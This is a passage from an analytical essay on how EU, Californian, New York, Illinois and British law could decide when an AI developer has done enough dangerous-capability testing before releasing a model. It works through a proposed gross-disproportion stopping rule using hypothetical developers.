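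According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that enforcement for older models starts in 2027. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had done too little elicitation, though how it would decide that is untested.

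Public reports only partly show how well developers meet the standard. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with the code's requirements, looking for details such as flexible token limits and repeated attempts. A developer may have done more than it published, and the AI Office receives fuller reports than the public does.

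### Article 9 and the argument for ALARP

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education. Article 9 requires their providers to manage risk. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, providers had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, traced the phrase "as far as possible" to European law on medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase much like ALARP. The standards body then clarified that, in Europe, manufacturers had to reduce risks without regard to economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis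 in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same evasion with AI, because a developer can always add one more precaution. They thought developers would treat the "state of the art" as the stopping point, which would let standards bodies and large technology companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Their example was Google, which had announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted after OpenAI became a serious competitor.

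They suggested ALARP as a compromise. It would let developers consider cost openly, but the gross disproportion test would still favour safety when the evidence was uncertain. They also thought ALARP suited AI because developers could be required to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit for precautions against greater dangers.

One objection is that a company weighing its own costs against other people's safety will tend to favour itself. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accepted that this objection was strong and proposed giving regulators and affected groups a say in what counts as acceptable. That would help with published guidance, but a regulator would still have trouble checking a developer's private estimate of how much one more test might find.

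They are also too confident about British law. They cite *Marshall v Gotham* alongside *Edwards* as authority for gross disproportion, although no judge in *Marshall* used that expression.

Lawmakers did not adopt ALARP. The Act passed in 2024 uses the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" in place of "as far as possible". It omits the Parliament's suggestion that a provider need only "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable. But it adopts an idea from the Council, which represents the member states, by limiting Article 9 to risks that providers may reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

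"Technically feasible" resembles the British term "practicable", which generally does not allow cost to be considered. The word "reasonably" might allow it, but this is untested. Either way, "technically feasible" limits how far providers must reduce risks. Article 9 separately limits the search for risks to those that are known or reasonably foreseeable, much as British law often words the two duties differently. It also requires testing against measures and thresholds that the provider has set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Article 9 is a poor fit for a search for unknown abilities in a general-purpose model, which Article 55 covers more directly.

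### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main testing duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must follow that framework and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model.

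California's law does not set a minimum amount of elicitation. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to ask its model a hundred plain questions, while another promises fine-tuning and a month of expert testing. If the first asks its questions and the second stops after two weeks to save money, only the second has clearly broken its framework. It cannot plead gross disproportion, because the law has no such defence. It could have changed its framework beforehand, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

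This gives developers a reason to promise little, but there are some restraints. A framework must describe how the company incorporates standards and industry-consensus best practices, and a nearly empty one might not count as a framework. The company also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it asked its model only plain questions and then announced that the model could not help an attacker, it might break that rule unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

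The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In the earlier invented example, one round of testing cost £8 million, so a company that had promised such a round might save money by skipping it and paying the penalty. The legislature declared that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this finding explains why the law is needed and does not create a separate duty. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so it would not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

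The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill described it as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the two laws as generally requiring developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. On that description, the RAISE Act would not specify how many attempts or how much fine-tuning is enough.

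Illinois goes further by requiring an independent auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will check a developer's compliance each year, starting in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates also wanted audits in the other two states, but lawmakers there dropped them. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, but has much less to check if the framework says only that the company "may consider" fine-tuning. Several voluntary frameworks use this wording for important steps. It is not yet known whether auditors will also criticise weak methods.

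Only a state's attorney general can enforce these laws. In Illinois, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

A commitment made under the European code could nevertheless become enforceable in California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) covers both the European code and SB 53, and includes a commitment to state-of-the-art elicitation. METR offers it as an illustration and does not claim that it would make risks acceptable. If a large developer published such a document as its Californian framework and then tested carelessly, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking the commitment.

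### Could the 1974 Act already reach a developer in Britain?

If section 3 applied to the release of a model, a British developer would already have an SFAIRP duty to the public. For it to apply, the release must first be part of how the employer conducts its undertaking. Courts interpret "undertaking" broadly. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a terrorist.

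*R v Mara* (1987) may be the closest precedent. A cleaning company left its machines at a shop for the shop's staff to use, and a faulty cable electrocuted one of the staff. The Court of Appeal treated leaving the machines there as part of the company's undertaking. A developer that runs a model on its own servers for customers is in a similar position. The comparison is weaker if somebody downloads the model, trains it further and uses it a year later.

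Testing by outside evaluators might also be part of the developer's undertaking. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords held that a chemical company's undertaking could include repairs by a contractor, and that whether it did was a question of fact. By analogy, a developer that hired a firm to test its model could not assume that the firm alone was responsible for any danger from the tests.

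The harm must concern health or safety. Harm from a biological weapon that a model helped somebody make would qualify, and so might harm from a model helping criminals disable a hospital's computers. The theft of money or data would not be enough on its own. This excludes much of what California's SB 53 covers, since a single billion-dollar loss of property can count as catastrophic under that law even if nobody is hurt.

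In most of these cases, a criminal would choose to misuse the model. *Tangerine* suggests that a court would ask whether the general kind of injury was foreseeable, and developers already test for this kind of misuse. But *Tangerine* involved a worker reaching into a machine, which is very different from a stranger planning an attack, and courts have not yet tested the point for AI.

Location is a further difficulty, because the Act covers only Great Britain and some offshore work. If a developer in London released a model worldwide, a prosecutor could rely solely on the risk to people in Britain. It would be harder to prosecute if the London office only did research and an American parent company trained and released the model. A court would then have to decide which company's undertaking had created the risk, and whether that company had conducted it in Britain.

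In its published approach to AI, HSE accepts that existing health and safety law applies to AI at work. It expects a risk assessment where a use of AI affects health and safety, and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. This approach clearly fits a warehouse where an AI-guided forklift might hit a visitor, but it is weak evidence that HSE would act against a developer because a stranger might misuse a general-purpose model.

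HSE's view matters in practice because, in England and Wales, a private person needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to prosecute under section 38 of the Act. Unless an inspector or public prosecutor chose to bring a case, the courts would probably never decide whether a developer had tested enough.

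## Could a gross disproportion test tell a developer when to stop?

A developer could use the gross disproportion test to decide when to stop repeating a method that no longer finds anything. The test often wouldn't settle whether to try a different method, because that depends on a probability nobody can estimate well. It would also need a separate limit on catastrophic risk and a decision about whether lost sales count as a cost. The rest of this section is a proposal, not existing law.

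### The candidate rule

A developer may stop eliciting and release its model when it meets three conditions:

1. It has done all the elicitation that relevant good practice requires.
2. On a cautious estimate, the remaining risk is not so high that it would be intolerable whatever it cost to reduce.
3. It can show that every further step available to it, alone or combined with others, would cost grossly more than the expected harm the step would avert.

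The first two conditions adapt HSE's policy, and the third adapts Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*. The developer has the burden of proof, as an accused employer does under section 40. It must subtract any harm the test itself might cause, and assume that it would respond lawfully to the result. If somebody later invents a better method, a developer that still offers the model must apply the rule again.

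*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how a framework like HSE's, with an upper and a lower risk threshold, could apply to AI. Between the thresholds, a company might go ahead once it had either reduced the risk until it was ALARP or gathered specific information. The paper does not specify how much information is enough, which the third condition is meant to settle.

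The rule rests on four premises:

- The developer can name its possible next steps.
- It can estimate how much each step would reduce the risk.
- It can measure the sacrifice.
- Somebody else can check its reasoning.

Naming the steps is fairly easy, at least for methods that already exist, but estimating their effect on risk is much harder. There is little data from past incidents, and a developer working alone lacks some of the information it needs. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about how many people might misuse them and how skilled those people are.

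*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that developers have little guidance on estimating risk from evaluation results. Researchers have made some progress by dividing cyberattacks into steps, estimating how much AI helps with each, and combining the results into nine risk models. But these models still depend heavily on expert judgement where there are no records of similar attacks.

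### Two developers

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each done everything good practice requires. Each wants to know whether its model could help someone disable a hospital's computers and kill patients. As in the earlier numerical example, releasing a model with this ability would cause £1 billion of harm with standard safeguards and £100 million with strong ones, which cost £20 million. The disproportion factor is 10, and a regulator would tolerate the remaining risk in both cases.

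Alder's model has solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks in each of the last three rounds. Between rounds, Alder doubled the computation, wrote new tools and fine-tuned the model on more examples. It now puts the chance that the model has the dangerous ability at 1 in 2,000, but cannot rule out a chance as high as 1 in 500. It could double the computation again, or pay specialists to spend a month on new methods. The table gives the most that the rule would require it to spend on each:

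| Next step | Cost | Chance of finding the ability if it exists | Limit if the ability has a 1 in 2,000 chance | Limit if the ability has a 1 in 500 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the computation | £400,000 | 2% | £90,000 | £360,000 |
| A month of specialist work | £3 million | 25% | £1.1 million | £4.5 million |

Alder does not have to double the computation under either estimate. Whether it has to pay for the specialists depends on which estimate is right, and the calculation alone cannot determine that. The answer changes at about 1 in 750.

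Because Alder bears the burden of proof, it should not be able to choose the estimate that saves it money. A sensible addition to the rule would require a developer to take any step that is worth its cost on an estimate the developer cannot rule out. Alder would then have to pay for the month of specialist work. If that month found nothing, the higher estimate would fall to about 1 in 670, and a second month would still be required. If the second month also found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 890, the spending limit would be £2.5 million, and Alder could stop. This assumes that the specialists try new ideas each month and would again find a quarter of such abilities.

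Birch's model solved 30 of the 100 tasks at first and 55 after specialists wrote better tools. Birch now puts the chance that the model has the dangerous ability at 1 in 20. Another month of the same work would cost £3 million and, with the same detection rate of 25 per cent, avert £11.25 million of expected harm. Because the harm averted exceeds the cost, Birch could not justify stopping even if the disproportion factor were 1.

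But strong safeguards would avert £45 million of expected harm for £20 million, so Birch has to install them now. Once it has, another month of testing can reduce the harm only if a bad result would lead Birch to withhold the model. Suppose withholding it would cost £200 million and avert the remaining £100 million of harm. At a factor of 10, that harm counts as £1 billion, £800 million more than the cost of withholding. The month has a 1.25 per cent chance of revealing the ability, so the month is worth £10 million and Birch must pay for it. At a factor of 3, it is worth only £1.25 million and Birch may stop.

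The rule therefore prevents Birch from releasing the model with standard safeguards, whichever factor a court chooses. The factor does determine whether Birch may stop testing after it installs the strong safeguards, but no court has fixed one.

Both calculations also require judgement about what the scores mean. Alder's flat results are fairly good evidence because it changed the method each time. Birch's jump might have come from repairing a fault in its test, in which case another jump is less likely. But such a fault would also show that Birch had been testing badly, which is a reason to distrust its other estimates.

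### Can a possible catastrophe make every test worthwhile?

The examples assume that the harm has a limit. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that this is the wrong way to think about the most advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published their essay, though they write only for themselves. They point out that a failed construction project cannot kill a billion people, whereas the worst outcome of AI development is the end of all life on Earth. If that harm is infinite, no test can cost too much, and the developer is never allowed to stop testing.

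Feakins and colleagues look to ALARP to ease this difficulty, but it cannot if the harm really is infinite. Any reduction in the chance of an infinite harm is worth an infinite amount, so no cost would be disproportionate.

One could make the harm finite by counting only people alive today. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 for each death prevented, eight billion deaths come to about £10.7 quadrillion. Alder would then have to pay for its £3 million month of testing if that month reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 36 billion. Nobody can say whether it would, so the calculation still gives no usable answer.

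Treating extinction as an infinite harm also gives a developer no way to choose between precautions. A week of elicitation, a better filter and stronger security against theft would all have infinite value if each reduced the chance of extinction even slightly. A developer without enough staff to do all three would have no reason to prefer the one that reduced it most.

The better reply is that the second condition should deal with catastrophe. HSE's framework forbids some risks almost regardless of cost, and a developer that cannot show the chance of extinction is tolerably low should not gain permission by running another round of tests. Collman and colleagues would probably agree, since they want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They consider disasters on this scale very likely. If they are right, the developer should not be building the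 model, so whether it runs one more test hardly matters.

This reply depends on somebody setting the limit, and limits in other industries vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Dutch nuclear regulators reduce the limit a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. They allow an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 1,000 deaths only once in a billion years. If the same formula applied to eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. No evidence about an AI model could show that its risk was that low, so a regulator would have to choose a less demanding limit and defend it politically.

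### The developer holds the evidence

Alder made the 1 in 2,000 estimate itself and saves money if the estimate is low. Koessler and colleagues warn that any rule tied to a risk estimate gives companies an incentive to understate the risk, and that the uncertainty in these estimates makes this easy to disguise. Collman and colleagues think developers already avoid honest estimates because these would discourage investors and alarm politicians. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none described a process for producing probabilities. Some of those frameworks have since changed.

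Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps only if somebody can challenge its figures. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish their estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, and how often their tests miss something, and to explain how they reached each one. They would accept disclosure to auditors and regulators with the power to stop the work where publication would be dangerous. Disclosure would expose a careless estimate, though putting a number on a guess can also make it look more scientific than it is.

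Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model, and would use them only as one consideration. A developer can still publish its best guess so that others can criticise it, while the regulator declines to base its decision on that guess alone.

They also suggest asking different people to estimate different parts of the risk. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate how much a model helps someone come up with the plan, and others how much it helps with obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Nobody could then easily adjust the final figure to suit the company. But the figure would still be too low if the experts were all too optimistic. If each of five experts gave a probability half as large as it should be, multiplying the five would give 1/32 of the correct figure.

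### Judging the decision after the harm

If a court examines a decision to stop testing, it will most likely do so after somebody has died, when everyone knows that the model had the ability. *Marshall* and *Slivak* both require the court to judge the precautions by what people could reasonably have known beforehand. A developer might still worry that a judge or jury would find it hard to believe that the chance had been only 1 in 2,000.

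Some of this scepticism would be justified. Suppose the court begins by thinking it 90 per cent likely that Alder's estimate was sound, and 10 per cent likely that a careful developer would have said 1 in 20. After learning that the model had the ability, the court should think it about 92 per cent likely that 1 in 20 was the right figure. The disaster is evidence against the estimate, but it is weaker evidence that Alder was careless, because a careful company can also misjudge a new technology.

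A developer can best protect itself by keeping a dated record of its reasoning, including a limit on acceptable risk that it set before seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues value thresholds partly because a company that sets its limit afterwards can always argue that the risk it took was acceptable.

Even with a good record, Alder could follow the rule honestly and still lose in court if the judge preferred a higher estimate. Approval from a regulator before release would reduce that risk, but would not necessarily bind a court. The rule may therefore disappoint a developer that wants a definite stopping point, although employers in other industries face the same uncertainty.

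### Does delay count as a sacrifice?

British law counts time as part of the sacrifice, so some delay counts. It is less clear whether an AI developer could also count the loss of customers to a competitor during an extra month of testing, and none of the British cases discussed here decides this.

Whether lost sales count would greatly affect when Alder has to run the test. On the earlier figures for a model earning £100 million a month, the delay would cost Alder about £420,000 in interest if its customers waited. Adding the £3 million for specialists, Alder would have to run the test if the chance of the dangerous ability were above about 1 in 660. If Alder could also count a full month of lost sales, it would have to run the test only if the chance were above about 1 in 22. At a factor of 10, Birch would have to run its next round before installing strong safeguards even if it counted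 lost sales, because its chance of finding the dangerous ability is 1 in 20.

There are good reasons not to count all of the £100 million. Most of it would go to another company, so society would lose much less than Alder. It would also be odd to let an employer leave out a safety guard because a less careful competitor might otherwise win the contract. If customers moved to a more dangerous model, that could be a reason to test less, but the developer should count the added danger as harm caused by the delay and produce evidence for it.

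Developers can avoid some delay by planning. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that before a company finishes training a model, it set its risk limit, study how harm could occur, and predict which safeguards it will need. Only measuring the finished model and searching for unexpected dangers would have to wait. A developer that starts this work late should not be able to count the whole delay as a cost of testing.

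The remaining delay should count as a cost to the developer, since otherwise a regulator could demand months of testing as if they cost nothing. A fair rule might count lost interest on deferred sales but exclude the loss of a competitive lead, though a court or Parliament would have to adopt it.

### Can a rival's carelessness lower the bar?

If criminals can already use another company's dangerous model, a developer may argue that testing and restricting its own would achieve little. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, some only implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The study describes their frameworks as they stood in October 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its framework.

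The clauses concern safeguards, but the argument would also affect the candidate rule, because a test averts less harm if attackers can use the rival's model instead. If nine in ten would do so, the limit on Alder's spending on specialists would fall from £4.5 million to £450,000, even on the higher estimate of the risk, and Alder could stop at once.

Alder would need evidence for the nine-in-ten figure. Attackers might not know what the rival's model can do, or might find it difficult to run. They might also get further by using both models. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge each other's capabilities and safeguards when they struggle to assess their own. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm additional people.

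The argument also becomes circular if everyone uses it. Two developers with similar models could each say that the other's release makes testing pointless, and neither would test. Koessler and colleagues note that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Small increases in risk also add up if many companies accept them. If ten companies each accept an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster because it seems minor, the combined extra chance is about 1 in 100.

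Under its policy, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

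A regulator could remove the circularity by telling each developer to assume that its rivals take the precautions the law requires. This would sometimes be wasteful, for instance when a rival has already let anyone download an equally dangerous model. But it would prevent the least careful company's conduct from determining how much testing the others have to do.

A developer that relaxed its precautions to match a rival might also find it harder to defend itself. Williams and colleagues argue that a company that once guarded against a danger can hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable. They compare AI developers to the owners of five asbestos mines. The same man worked at all five, and exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each owner could say that its own precautions would not have prevented his illness, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable. Section 3 of the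 1974 Act could be stricter still, because the prosecution does not have to prove that the developer's model caused an injury.

### How four alternatives would treat the same developers

Other stopping rules would treat Alder and Birch differently:

| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 10 | Need not double the computation, but may have to pay for specialists | Must install strong safeguards and keep testing |
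| Fixed minimum protocol | May stop | May stop |
| Presumption below a stated risk level | May stop if it is below the level | Must continue or add safeguards |
| Independent evaluator's sign-off | Depends on the evaluator | Evaluator would probably refuse |
| Plain proportionality | May stop | Must install strong safeguards, then may stop |

A fixed protocol is the easiest to follow and check, but it gives the wrong answer for Birch, whose results suggest there is more to find. Feakins and colleagues object more generally to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its use. This is a good objection to a protocol that claims to be sufficient, but it is weaker against one that sets only a minimum.

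The protocol could include a stopping rule based on results. For example, a developer might have to continue until three different methods in a row each added less than one task out of 100. Under that rule, Alder could stop but Birch would have to continue. Nobody would have to estimate a probability or put a value on a death. A developer could cheat by choosing three weak methods, so somebody would have to approve them. The rule would also require the same effort for a minor danger as for a severe one.

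A presumption like the one Fingleton proposed for nuclear sites would let a developer stop below a stated level of risk unless there was a strong reason to continue. Campos and colleagues suggest translating the acceptable risk into scores that a company can measure, and pairing each score with the safeguards it requires. If the regulator presumed that standard safeguards were enough for any model that solved fewer than 35 of the 100 tasks, Alder could stop with a score of 12, but Birch could not stop with a score of 55.

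But Birch would have qualified one round earlier, when its score was 30. Collman and colleagues criticise developers for treating test scores as an upper bound on what a model can do, when they are only a lower bound. A presumption based on scores would favour the developer that tested least, so it would have to apply only after the developer had completed a demanding minimum protocol. Crossing the threshold could also trigger further evaluations, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

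An independent evaluator could make judgments that can't be reduced to a formula, such as whether Alder's three methods were well chosen or whether Birch had merely repaired a fault. But it is difficult to make the evaluator independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined what it could examine, and might be able to prevent it from publishing criticism. They also report that evaluators who see only a model's answers tend to miss risks, while giving them deeper access raises concerns about security and trade secrets.

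Several reforms could help, including pooled funding, a regulator's list that assigns evaluators in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. But these might make evaluators too cautious. An evaluator that would be blamed for a missed danger, and would lose nothing from delay, has good reason to keep asking for another month. It would need a standard for deciding when to sign, and gross disproportion could be that standard.

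Plain proportionality compares cost and benefit without giving safety extra weight. Alder could stop on either of its estimates, since the specialists' month is worth only £450,000 even on the higher one. Birch would have to install strong safeguards but would not have to test further, because withholding the model would cost more than the harm averted. This is reasonable if the estimates are good, but plain proportionality leaves very little margin for error if Birch's model is several times more likely to be dangerous than Birch thinks.

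A broader version of proportionality would also count the benefits of releasing the model, as Fingleton wants for nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues say that how an AI system's benefits compare with its harms is the central question in setting an acceptable risk. They consider it extremely difficult to answer, partly because a company's revenue may not reflect scientific advances. Birch could probably describe large medical benefits, but it would be hard to estimate how much a month's delay would reduce them.

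A regulator could combine these rules by requiring a minimum protocol that continues until results level off, having an independent evaluator approve the methods, and applying the gross disproportion test only to expensive steps beyond the protocol. Birch would then have to keep testing until its results leveled off before anyone argued about cost. The month of specialist work would be the only omission Alder had to justify, and the evaluator could challenge Alder's estimate before the release.
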